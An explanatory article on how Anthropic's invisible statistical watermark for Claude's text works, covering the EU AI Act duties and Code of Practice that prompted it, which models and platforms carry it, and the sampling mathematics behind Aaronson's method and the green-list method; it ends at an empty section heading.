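# How Anthropic's invisible Claude text watermark works

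## What did Anthropic announce in August 2026?

Claude is a family of large language models, programs that write text in reply to a prompt. In August 2026, its developer, the American company Anthropic, announced that new Claude models would watermark the text they write. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the words Claude chooses at the many points where several words would work about equally well. A secret number called the watermark key determines the pattern. Readers cannot see the pattern, but someone who has the key can test a passage for it. Claude does not add anything to the text, such as a visible label or invisible characters.

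In the same announcement, Anthropic said image files would carry a signed note about their origin. It attributed both measures to the European Union's AI Act, which requires AI providers to mark generated content.

### How the details came out

Anthropic first disclosed its marking plan on a support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates the update that set out the plan to 10 August. Anthropic has since rewritten the page several times, so press reports from that week are a better guide to what it first promised. A blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), reproduced the page's summary on 11 August. According to the summary, Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August would support marking from their first day, older models would follow, and Anthropic would help outsiders detect the marks.

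The blog said Anthropic had "rolled out" watermarking from 2 August, which is more than the passage it reproduced supports. The date determined which new models had to carry marks at launch, and on 14 August Anthropic was still writing about "future Claude models".

Larger outlets picked up the story on 12 August. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press offices could end up with an AI signature on a release that a person drafted and Claude only tidied or translated. A report by the news agency AFP, published in Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic To Add Invisible Watermark To Text Processed by Claude* (2026), also stressed that the mark would mean Claude had processed a text, not necessarily that Claude had written it.

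On 13 August, Montti (2026), in *Why Anthropic's Claude Watermark May Be A New Text-Marking Method*, still described the watermark's method as a secret and tried to infer it from what Anthropic had revealed. Anthropic explained the method a day later in a question-and-answer post, *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a two-year-old method from Google DeepMind. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, presented SynthID-Text as fit for commercial use and reported that Google's Gemini chatbot already used it.

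Anthropic revised this August explainer too. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who read the post early and recorded a lecture on the subject that month, recalled that it was much shorter at first, so some of its sentences may have been added after 14 August. The central claims were in place by 17 August, when Simons (2026) listed them in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*.

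### What Anthropic claimed

Across the help article and the explainer, Anthropic made these claims about the text mark:

- Readers cannot perceive it, and it does not change the meaning or readability of a response.
- According to the August wording that PPC Land quoted, "it will travel with the text when it's copied and pasted elsewhere". It may also survive some editing.
- It has no practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's output. Anthropic said that its internal tests had found no effect on creativity either.
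- It involves no hidden characters.
- It requires no extra tokens, the units in which a model produces text, so Claude costs the same to use. The effect on speed is negligible.
- It holds no information about the user, and nobody can trace it to a person, an organisation or a conversation.
- It can indicate that Claude was probably involved with a text at some point. It cannot separate text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

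The help article describes a watermark woven "directly into the text itself", while the explainer says that nothing is added. These statements are compatible because a language model makes many of its word choices by chance.

### How a language model picks its next word

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or, according to Google DeepMind (2024), as little as a single character. (Anthropic's explainer uses "words" for simplicity.) The slides for the lecture *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026) show one step of the process. Software first converts the prompt "The capital of Germany is" into five numbers, one for each token. The model uses these numbers to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which can have up to about 250,000 entries in current models. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that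 add up to one, called the next-token distribution. The software then picks a token according to these probabilities, here "Berlin", appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

The picking step, called sampling, involves chance. Anthropic's example is a sentence that breaks off after "The weather today was cold and…". Claude would almost never continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both plausible, and a reader would hardly care which one appears. For a nearly identical sentence, Raschka gave illustrative probabilities of 0.50 for "grey", 0.30 for "overcast", 0.15 for "gloomy" and 0.05 for "cloudy". One simple way to sample is to lay these end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draw a random number. A number below 0.50 gives "grey", one from 0.50 to 0.80 gives "overcast", and so on. Each run draws a new number, so the same prompt can produce "overcast"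 once and "grey" the next time. This is one reason a chatbot seldom answers a question twice in the same words.

Developers can adjust how adventurous the draw is. The usual control is temperature, written τ. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

A low temperature widens the gaps in probability between likely and unlikely tokens, and a high one narrows them. Two related settings exclude the least likely tokens. The top_k setting keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top_p keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold.

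How open the choice remains after all this has a measure, entropy. In bits it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when one token is certain and reaches 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely. Applying both formulas to the four weather words, and taking Raschka's figures as the distribution at a temperature of 1, gives:

| Temperature | grey | overcast | gloomy | cloudy | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
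| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 1.89 |

In Raschka's demonstration about the capital of Germany, "Berlin" had a probability of about 99.9%, and he got it 9,997 times in 10,000 samples. The entropy there is close to a hundredth of a bit, and he added that a real model would give "Berlin" an even higher probability.

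A watermark of this kind works through the random draw that picks each word, so it needs entropy, meaning more than one plausible next word. Ordinarily, an arbitrary generator supplies the random numbers for the draw. Anthropic said that with the watermark, the key and a few of the preceding words determine the pick instead. Programmers do something similar with a random seed, a starting number that makes a random sequence repeatable. In Raschka's illustration, seed 42 always yields "overcast" and seed 99 always yields "grey". SynthID-Text computes a fresh seed for each token and uses it to run a small tournament among candidate words. Anthropic stressed that this does not tilt Claude towards "grey" in general, since the preceding words differ from one sentence to the next. It also does not introduce words that Claude would not have considered, such as "nubilous", an obscure synonym for cloudy.

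One such choice reveals nothing, but a text contains many. Raschka wrote a short paragraph about a cold day that contains seven interchangeable pairs, including "light" or "gentle" for the breeze and "cup" or "mug" for the tea. The seven choices allow 2⁷ = 128 versions, all natural English, so a reader has no reason to find any of them odd. Someone with the key can check whether a version is one that the key makes more likely.

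### What the watermark is not

Three other techniques have similar names or purposes and are easily confused with the statistical watermark in coverage of AI marking.

Hidden characters are the closest comparison. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes several that appear as a blank or not at all. A narrow no-break space, for instance, looks like an ordinary space but has a different number. In 2025 the company Rumi Technologies found such spaces in longer texts from two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI replied that they were a "quirk" of training, not a watermark. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* expressed some doubt about this explanation because the placement looked systematic.

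An earlier hidden marker in Anthropic's own software may explain some of the suspicion that met the August announcement. An independent developer known as Thereallo took apart Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found that it could hide a signal in the line stating the day's date. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) reports that the signal depended on the internet address through which the user reached Claude and on whether the computer's clock was set to one of two Chinese time zones. An Anthropic engineer reportedly said that the company had begun the experiment in March to deter unauthorised resellers and rivals who train their own models on Claude's output. Anthropic removed the code. Unlike the watermark, which is in Claude's output and by Anthropic's account reveals nothing about the user, this marker was in text sent to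 Anthropic and revealed something about the user's computer.

File metadata is information that a file stores alongside its visible content, such as the date and camera model in a photograph. Anthropic adds a cryptographically signed note called a Content Credential to the metadata of images, without changing the picture itself.

AI-detection software works without any cooperation from the company whose model wrote the text. The makers of Pangram, a well-known example, do not have Anthropic's key, so their program judges a text by its style. Anthropic mentioned two habits that such software can pick up: frequent use of the word "quietly" and of sentences built on the pattern "this isn't [X], it's [Y]". A single detector can cover many models, including those that carry no watermark, but the stylistic signs it relies on change as models and writers do. Dathathri and colleagues pointed out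 that these detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, and need constant retraining as models come to write more like people. According to its release notes, Pangram (2026) released version 3.3 on 13 May and had issued two further updates by 18 May, the second of which could change up to 3% of verdicts. OpenAI gave up on its own detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy, as Information Age recalled. In the same article, T. J. Thomson of RMIT University judged watermarks "much more precise and reliable" for the one model they belong to, but useless for any other.

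### Why the mark survives copy and paste

Copying plain text transfers only the characters and their order, so a document's metadata does not follow a paragraph pasted into an email. Sharing the whole file may not preserve the metadata either. PPC Land, citing the August help article, reported that converting a file, re-saving it or taking a screenshot can strip it.

The watermark consists of the words and their order, so copying the words copies the watermark. Testing a copy requires nothing from the original file. In their experiments, Dathathri and colleagues computed each token's seed from the key and the four preceding tokens, which are copied with the passage. Someone who retyped the text exactly from a printed page would also reproduce the watermark.

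Hidden characters usually survive pasting too, but a single search-and-replace can delete them all without altering a word. To weaken the statistical watermark, an editor has to change the wording, and without the key the editor cannot tell which words matter. Raschka noted in a written summary of the method that a thorough clean-up means swapping words in many places, possibly for worse ones.

### What "model-level" means

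Anthropic said in August 2026 that it would apply the watermark "at the model level", so the mark does not depend on which product someone uses to access Claude. According to Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026), the watermark covers the Claude app, the programming interface for developers, Claude Code and two other Anthropic products, as well as supported models offered through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A company that builds its own writing tool on a supported Claude model therefore gets marked text, whether or not its customers know the tool uses Claude.

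The published method adds the watermark as the model generates text, although the phrase could suggest that Anthropic trains it into the model. Dathathri and colleagues write that SynthID-Text "does not affect LLM training and modifies only the sampling procedure". The model computes its next-token distribution as usual, and the software applies the watermark when it picks a token from that distribution. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes the public code, which has the same design, as a "logits processor", an add-on that acts on the model's scores during generation. Anthropic has called its watermark a version of this method but has not published its own code, so the paper is a guide to Claude's watermark, which may differ in detail.

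If Claude's version follows the paper here, Anthropic can add the mark to older models without retraining them, which fits its promise to extend marking to those models. Whoever runs the sampling also controls whether the mark is added. Claude's users receive only the finished text, but Dathathri and colleagues conceded that a watermark is hard to enforce on models that anyone can download, since users can run them without the watermarking step.

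## Why does Claude mark its output, and where do the marks apply?

Anthropic marks Claude's output because Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required it to since 2 August 2026. The article sets a goal and lets companies choose the method. A voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic signed in July 2026, has more specific rules, including one that calls for an invisible watermark in text. Anthropic also does more than the law requires in some respects, most notably by marking text for users outside the EU.

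### What the law requires

The current text of Article 50(2), on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires companies that provide AI systems generating audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Software has to be able to read the mark, but people do not have to be able to see it. In guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) said the aim was to help people tell AI-generated content from other content and verify its origin. The intended beneficiaries include anyone likely to come across such content, as well as regulators, researchers, the media, online platforms and rights holders.

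The duty falls on the provider, wherever it is based. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it. Anthropic sells Claude in Europe, so it has to comply.

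The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". A provider judging feasibility can consider the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. This qualification matters a great deal for text, because a paragraph has perhaps a hundred word choices in which to hide a signal, many of them forced, whereas a photograph has millions of pixels. Without the qualification, probably no existing text watermark could comply, since a thorough rewrite removes it.

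Under Article 50(4), deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, must disclose that a text is artificial if they publish AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An invisible watermark does not affect the duty, which concerns what readers can see.

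Private users have no such duties. The European Commission gives the example of a student who uses AI to write homework. Someone who makes a deep fake for a personal Christmas card does not have to label it, but the provider of the AI system still has to mark it. The same applies to text, so Anthropic could not meet its obligation by marking only business customers' output. Search Engine Journal, citing Forbes, noted that Claude's users cannot opt out of the mark.

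### What the law leaves out

Article 50(2) does not apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists grammar and spell-checking, format conversion and minor cropping among the Commission's examples. Certain systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt.

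The Commission's guidelines exclude several kinds of output from the duty, including source code, short strings of numbers or letters, and messages between machines that no person reads. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, adds image captions, interface labels and AI-generated translations to the list.

Claude's watermark also appears in some output that is exempt from the marking duty, which Anthropic is free to mark anyway. Anthropic said in its August explainer that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chooses every word of it. Code can carry it too, in places such as comments where the wording is arbitrary. Anthropic has not explained why it marks exempt output, but the published method suggests a reason. The software applies the watermark each time it picks a token, and at that level a translation looks much like an essay. To leave out the exempt cases, Anthropic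 would have to classify each request first. Proofreading is the most contested case, because a user may get a mark on a text that is almost entirely their own.

Article 50 applies to complete AI systems released under an open licence, but not to developers that release only an open-source component, such as a model for others to build into their own systems. Some freely available models can therefore lawfully come without a watermark, although the Commission encourages their developers to add marking where they can.

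### When the duty began and who enforces it

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. That date has passed, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Content that was already available before 2 August does not need a mark.

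The Act sets these dates for AI systems, but Anthropic applies them to models. A system is a complete product, such as a chatbot, and the model is the component that produces the text. According to the European Commission's guidelines, Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, but a company that provides both the model and the system can put the marking in the model. Anthropic has done this, so it can describe its progress model by model.

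National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as Anthropic does with the Claude app. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can also impose daily penalty payments on a company that, for example, refuses to hand over information or submit to an inspection.

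### What the Code of Practice requires for text

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers providers guidance on what counts as an adequate mark. Independent experts drafted it, and the final version came out on 10 June 2026 after two earlier drafts. The Commission stresses that signing is voluntary but the duties in Article 50 are binding. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

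Signing the Code brings some legal certainty, although the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says they may have to compare their own measures with those in the Code and may receive more requests for information. Providers that sign must accept all of Section 1, on marking and detection, and deployers must accept all of Section 2, on visible labels.

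For most content, Section 1 of the Code requires at least two layers of marking, including signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. This applies to images, audio, video and "containerised text", meaning text in a file format that can hold metadata. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, has nowhere to store metadata, so the Code requires only the watermark. In Claude's case, this is an invisible pattern in its word choices, and if editing destroys the pattern, there is no signed metadata to check instead.

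Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, which is very roughly 150 words of English. The Code exempts "very short text", and the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) takes this to mean anything under 200 tokens. The drafters acknowledged that watermarks in texts above the threshold may still be less reliable than in very long ones, so a 250-token answer could comply with the Code and still be too short for reliable detection. Anthropic has not announced a minimum length of its own, and says in the help article that the watermark applies to all text that supported models generate.

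The Code lets providers choose their watermarking technique. They can add the watermark after the text is complete (post-hoc watermarking) or during generation (model watermarking). The Code encourages but does not require model developers to add it during generation, so that companies building products on their models get the watermark too. Freshfields notes that earlier drafts were stricter on this point. Anthropic's decision to mark "at the model level" follows the recommendation.

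A provider could instead log its outputs and later check a text against the log. Unlike a watermark, a log would require the provider to store what its system wrote for people. The Code's drafters thought logging might suit text in particular, but the Code permits it only as an optional supplement, with limits on what a provider keeps and for how long. Anthropic does not list logging among its techniques for Claude.

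Signatories may not sell or advertise tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks. They may later switch to a different marking technique if they can prove to the authorities that it performs at least as well on all four legal requirements. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities may review.

### Who may use the detectors

Signatories must also provide a way to detect their marks, because a mark is of little use to readers who cannot test for it. The detector must generally be free, and it must be available to the general public if they may encounter the content. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if the detector is expensive to run.

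The Code makes an exception for free-form text: a signatory may restrict the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, because text watermarks are less reliable and "may produce misleading or low-confidence results". These experts include regulators, law enforcement, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational and research organisations, and civil society groups. Signatories must give them free access with no limit on the number of requests. Anthropic has used the exception, and its text detector is in private preview for organisations of this kind and some business customers.

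The restriction is meant to last only until better methods become the state of the art, but the Code sets no end date. A sensible reason for it is that a member of the public could easily take a weak result as proof. It also creates an imbalance, because a university can obtain access as an educational organisation, while a student whose essay it tests is not on the list and may be unable to check the result.

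Anyone who uses a detector has to submit the text, which may be confidential. Signatories may use it only to look for marks and for narrow purposes such as preventing abuse, and must delete it immediately afterwards. On request, they must provide the result as a digitally signed file with a timestamp and a hash, a short code computed from the text. With this file, someone can show later which text the detector examined. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still recognises older marks.

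A further problem is that each company's detector finds only that company's marks. Someone with a text of unknown origin would have to try Anthropic's detector, then Google's, then OpenAI's. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. Freshfields describes four ways to do it:

- a standard interface that passes a query on to the right detector;
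- a publicly readable signpost in the content that points to the right detector;
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories;
- any other solution that achieves comparable interoperability.

A signpost seems difficult for plain text, where a marker that anyone can read would also be easy to find and remove.

### Which companies have signed

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 in its list of 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. The Commission described about half of the original group as small and recent companies, and the deployers range from Lufthansa to Greek news sites. The November list of providers did not include Amazon, Elon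 Musk's company xAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These companies cannot use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the law, but they are not necessarily breaking it.

A provider of text-generating AI that signs the code commits to watermarking text, but the main signatories started from different positions. Google's Gemini chatbot was already using SynthID-Text in 2024. When Google announced its signature on 24 July, its head of EU public policy, Massin (2026), pointed to SynthID in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* and named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in its work on transparency across platforms. OpenAI had also set out how it would comply, but Axios reported in August that its watermarking efforts were mainly for images and audio, not text. Anthropic said that month that other major developers would be adding watermarks too. Meta, Microsoft,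 Mistral and Cohere have made the same commitment as Anthropic. The deadline for their existing systems passed on 2 December, but a signature alone does not show whether, or how, any of them now marks text.

### Why Anthropic marks text worldwide

The AI Act is a European law, but Anthropic applies the watermark wherever it offers Claude. In August, Anthropic said this was because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". It added that it would keep evaluating other approaches, so worldwide marking may not be permanent.

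Anthropic did not explain why regional marking is difficult, but one obstacle is probably that people send text across borders. A consultant in Chicago may ask Claude for a report and send it to a client in Paris, and the Act covers providers outside the EU when people use their output inside the EU. Anthropic has no way of knowing where the report will end up when Claude writes it. Marking text based on the user's location would leave some text in Europe unmarked, and users could avoid the mark by appearing to connect from another country. When other companies build products on Claude, Anthropic may see only the location of the company's servers.

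Press coverage, including Stanciuc's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026), emphasised that the marks would not be confined to Europe. Euronews' *EU compliance, delivered globally* (2026) pointed out that they would apply "whether or not the user is anywhere near Brussels". An alternative headline for the same article, "EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide", was more critical. The objection is that people in countries with no such law receive marked text they cannot refuse, because of a European law they had no say in.

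That headline is only partly fair. EU law requires Anthropic to mark output that people use in the EU, but Anthropic chose to extend the mark to everyone else, even if the alternatives were unattractive. "Expose" is also too strong for a mark that readers cannot see and that, by Anthropic's account, reveals nothing about the user. But the objection is still partly valid, because a detector can flag a text by someone who has never been to Europe, and that person may live under rules without any of the Act's safeguards on how others use the result.

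Companies in other industries also often adopt EU standards everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than running one, a tendency known as the Brussels effect. Marking Claude's output worldwide has unusually few drawbacks if Anthropic is right that the watermark does not affect quality, price or speed.

### Which models and platforms are covered

When Anthropic published its plans in August, the help article did not name any model that already carried a mark, as Search Engine Journal observed. Anthropic later added a table of supported models that covers, for each model, text watermarks in Anthropic's own products, text watermarks on other companies' cloud platforms, and Content Credentials in files. The versions of 10 November and 3 December 2026 compare as follows.

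| Claude models | 10 November | 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos 5.1 and 5.2; Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5 | All three | All three |
| Mythos 5; Opus 4.7 | All three, with the rollout on Amazon Bedrock due to finish that day | All three |
| Sonnet 4.6 | All three, with the same note on Bedrock and a caveat about settings | All three, with the caveat about settings |
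| Opus 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.5; Haiku 4.5 | One of the three | All three, with the caveat about settings |
| Opus 3 | Not listed | Partial support, with the note "first-party surfaces only" and the caveat about settings |

In Anthropic's November version, 14 of the 18 listed models had all three kinds of support, though Anthropic was still completing the rollout for three of them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. By December, 18 of 19 had all three, after four older models moved up from one kind of support and Opus 3 joined the list. The EU's deadline for older systems was 2 December, between the two versions, so the timing is consistent with Anthropic's promise to add marking to earlier models during the transition period.

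Anthropic also warns that text from some models may not reliably carry the watermark if someone changes temperature, top_p or top_k from its default value. This warning applied only to Sonnet 4.6 in November, but by December it applied to six models: Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has not said why these models are affected and newer ones are not. A tick for one of the six is therefore less reliable than a tick for a newer model, particularly in products whose developers adjust these settings.

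The text watermark covers the Claude app, Claude Code, Claude Cowork, Claude Tag and the Claude Platform, which is the developer interface. It also covers Claude on three outside cloud platforms: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Content Credentials are available in fewer places because Anthropic adds them only where a platform offers Claude's features for creating files. Anthropic lists those places as the Claude apps, the Claude Platform (including the version on AWS) and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. A customer can therefore get watermarked text from a cloud service that does not offer signed image files.

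Businesses that build on Claude can still have their own legal duties despite the automatic watermark. A company that sells a writing assistant under its own name in the EU is itself a provider under the Act, even if Claude generates all the text. The European Commission's Code allows such a company to rely on the model developer's marks and detectors, but the company remains responsible for whether its output complies. Anthropic therefore advises its business customers to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires. A company that runs one of the six older models at an unusual temperature would have particular reason to do so.

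## How can a secret key leave a pattern without changing the odds of each word?

Anthropic chose its method from a family that keeps the model's probabilities but uses a secret key to compute the random numbers that pick each word. Each word still comes up as often as the model's probabilities imply, but someone with the key can recompute the numbers and find that the words fit them more closely than they would by chance.

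### Dice and the digits of pi

Anthropic illustrated the idea with the board game Monopoly, in which players roll dice to decide how far to move. Suppose they instead use the digits of pi, starting at an arbitrary place, such as the 1,012,845th digit after the decimal point, and taking the next digit for each move. To imitate a six-sided die, they would have to skip 0, 7, 8 and 9. The game plays out much as it would with dice, but someone who knows the starting place could compare a record of the moves with pi. Ten moves in a row would match by luck only about once in 60 million games, so a match would be strong evidence that the players had used pi.

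Unlike the digits of pi, which anyone can look up, a real watermark's numbers depend on a secret key. The players in this example also use the digits in a fixed order, so one missing move would misalign every later comparison. A text watermark has to remain detectable when words are deleted, so SynthID-Text computes each number from the few tokens before it. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that the numbers line up again within a few tokens of an edit.

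### From the key to a number for each word

To generate marked text, the software repeats four steps for every token:

1. It combines the key with the last few tokens and puts them through a hash function, a procedure that turns any input into an arbitrary-looking number. This number is the seed.
2. From the seed, it computes a pseudorandom number for each candidate token.
3. It chooses a token by a fixed rule that takes account of both these numbers and the model's probabilities.
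4. It adds the token to the text and starts again. The last few tokens are now different, so the seed is too.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes one simple version of the hash. The software goes through the preceding tokens one at a time. For each one, it updates a running total using the token's number in the vocabulary and a secret constant, then keeps the remainder after dividing by 2⁶⁴ − 1. The final total is the seed.

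The numbers in step 2 are pseudorandom, meaning they look random but come from a fixed calculation. *CertMark* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026), which describes a related watermarking scheme, states that the same key and words always give the same number, and that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the numbers from truly random ones.

These two properties let a detector work from the text alone. It splits the text into tokens and, at each position, uses the key and the same few preceding tokens to recompute the numbers that the software used during generation. It does not need the model or the user's prompt, because the numbers depend only on the key and on words in the text. The first few tokens of a passage do not have enough tokens before them, so CertMark's text-only detector skips them.

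Developers have to compromise on how many preceding tokens to base the seed on. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) point out that if the seed depends on five tokens, changing one word alters the seeds for the next five positions, which makes the mark easier to damage. If it depends on only one token, an attacker who collects enough marked text can count which words tend to follow each token and work out part of the secret pattern. Dathathri and colleagues used four tokens in their experiments. Anthropic has not given a number for Claude.

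### Aaronson's rule for choosing a word

Anthropic traces this family of methods to a proposal that Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, made in 2022 while on leave at OpenAI. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson starts with an easy case, where the model gives several tokens the same probability. The software uses the secret key to compute a number for each of these tokens and picks the one with the largest number. Each token has the same chance of getting the largest number, so the choice looks uniformly random to anyone without the key.

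Usually the probabilities are unequal, and then this simple rule fails. With two candidates, a word that should appear 5% of the time would win half the time. The rule therefore has to favour likely words by exactly the right amount. Aaronson gave his solution in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, and the key and the preceding tokens give it a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, the software chooses the token with the largest value of

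rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so this formula reduces the numbers of unlikely tokens the most. For a token with a probability of 0.05, the power is 20, which turns even a high number such as 0.9 into 0.12. The token can still be chosen, but only if its number is very close to 1. For a token with a probability of 0.95, the power is about 1.05 and the number hardly changes.

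Take Anthropic's sentence about the weather, and suppose that the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. If the key and the preceding words give "overcast" the number 0.5 and "grey" 0.7, the scores are

- overcast: 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.315
- grey: 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.410

and the software writes "grey". The table adds three other sentences with invented numbers. To keep the comparison simple, the model's probabilities are the same each time.

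| Preceding words | r for overcast | r for grey | Score for overcast | Score for grey | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| today was cold and | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.315 | 0.410 | grey |
| morning was damp and | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.689 | 0.410 | overcast |
| weekend was wet and | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.134 | 0.018 | overcast |
| evening was dull and | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.427 | 0.341 | overcast |

In the last row, "grey" has the larger number but isn't chosen, because the model gives it a lower probability. The key favours "grey" after some phrases and "overcast" after others, and only someone with the key can tell which.

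Researchers usually call this method Gumbel-max sampling, after an older statistical technique that picks the same winner with a different formula. OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner built a working prototype, but OpenAI never deployed it. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson says the company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike the idea and switch to a competitor. He calls the method that Google DeepMind later deployed in Gemini "extremely similar" to his own.

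### Why each word keeps its odds

A raffle shows why the formula works. Six of the ten tickets are for "overcast" and four are for "grey". Someone writes a random number on each ticket, and the ticket with the highest number wins. Every ticket has the same chance, so "overcast" wins six times in ten.

Aaronson's rule produces the same odds with one random number per word instead of one per ticket. The highest of six random numbers between 0 and 1 has the same distribution as one random number raised to the power 1/6, and the highest of four has the same distribution as one raised to the power 1/4. So the software could compare r^(1/6) for "overcast" with r^(1/4) for "grey", where r is each word's own random number. Raising both to the tenth power doesn't change which is larger and gives Aaronson's scores, r^(1/0.6) and r^(1/0.4).

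To prove this in general, let sᵢ = rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) be the score of token i, and suppose the numbers rᵢ are independent and uniformly random.

- The score sᵢ is below a value x exactly when rᵢ is below x^(pᵢ), which happens with probability x^(pᵢ). The probability density of sᵢ at x is therefore pᵢ · x^(pᵢ − 1).
- If token i scores x, it wins when all the other tokens score less. The probability of this is the product of x^(pⱼ) over the other tokens. Their probabilities add up to 1 − pᵢ, so the product is x^(1 − pᵢ).
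- Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all possible scores gives

P(token i wins) = ∫₀¹ pᵢ · x^(pᵢ − 1) · x^(1 − pᵢ) dx = ∫₀¹ pᵢ dx = pᵢ.

The powers of x cancel and leave the model's own probability. This holds for any number of tokens and any set of probabilities.

*A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) considers whether a different formula could do the same job. It adds the natural requirement that if two tokens merge into one, the formula should give the merged token their combined probability. In the raffle, this would mean pooling two words' tickets. The paper shows that Aaronson's formula is essentially the only one of its kind that meets this requirement.

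### The green list, which changes the odds

Software by Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland also computes a seed from the preceding text, but uses it to divide the whole vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The division changes from one position to the next. In the simplest version, the software never picks a red token. This makes the mark easy to detect but can ruin the text. For example, the next word after "Barack" is almost certainly "Obama", which may be on the red list.

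Their main version is gentler. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token before the software converts the scores into probabilities. A δ of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. An almost certain token remains very likely even if it is red. If "Obama" is red with a probability of 99.9% and every alternative is green, its probability falls only to 99.3%.

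The effect is much larger when several words are plausible. The table applies the method to the same two weather words, assuming that δ is 2 and that each word is equally likely to be green or red.

| Colours | How often | overcast | grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words the same colour | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Overcast green, grey red | 1/4 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Overcast red, grey green | 1/4 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
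| Average | | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Even averaged over all the possible lists, "overcast" has a probability of 0.57 instead of 0.60. This change to the model's output is small here, but a larger δ increases it. In return, developers get a strong mark that is easy to check. In one example by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a quarter of the vocabulary was green at each step. A 36-token passage by a human writer should therefore contain about 9 green tokens, but the marked passage contained 28.

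Anthropic says the watermark changes only the source of the randomness. That would be false if the watermark used a green list, but it is consistent with Aaronson's method and with SynthID-Text in the configuration its developers call non-distortionary.

### What "non-distortionary" means

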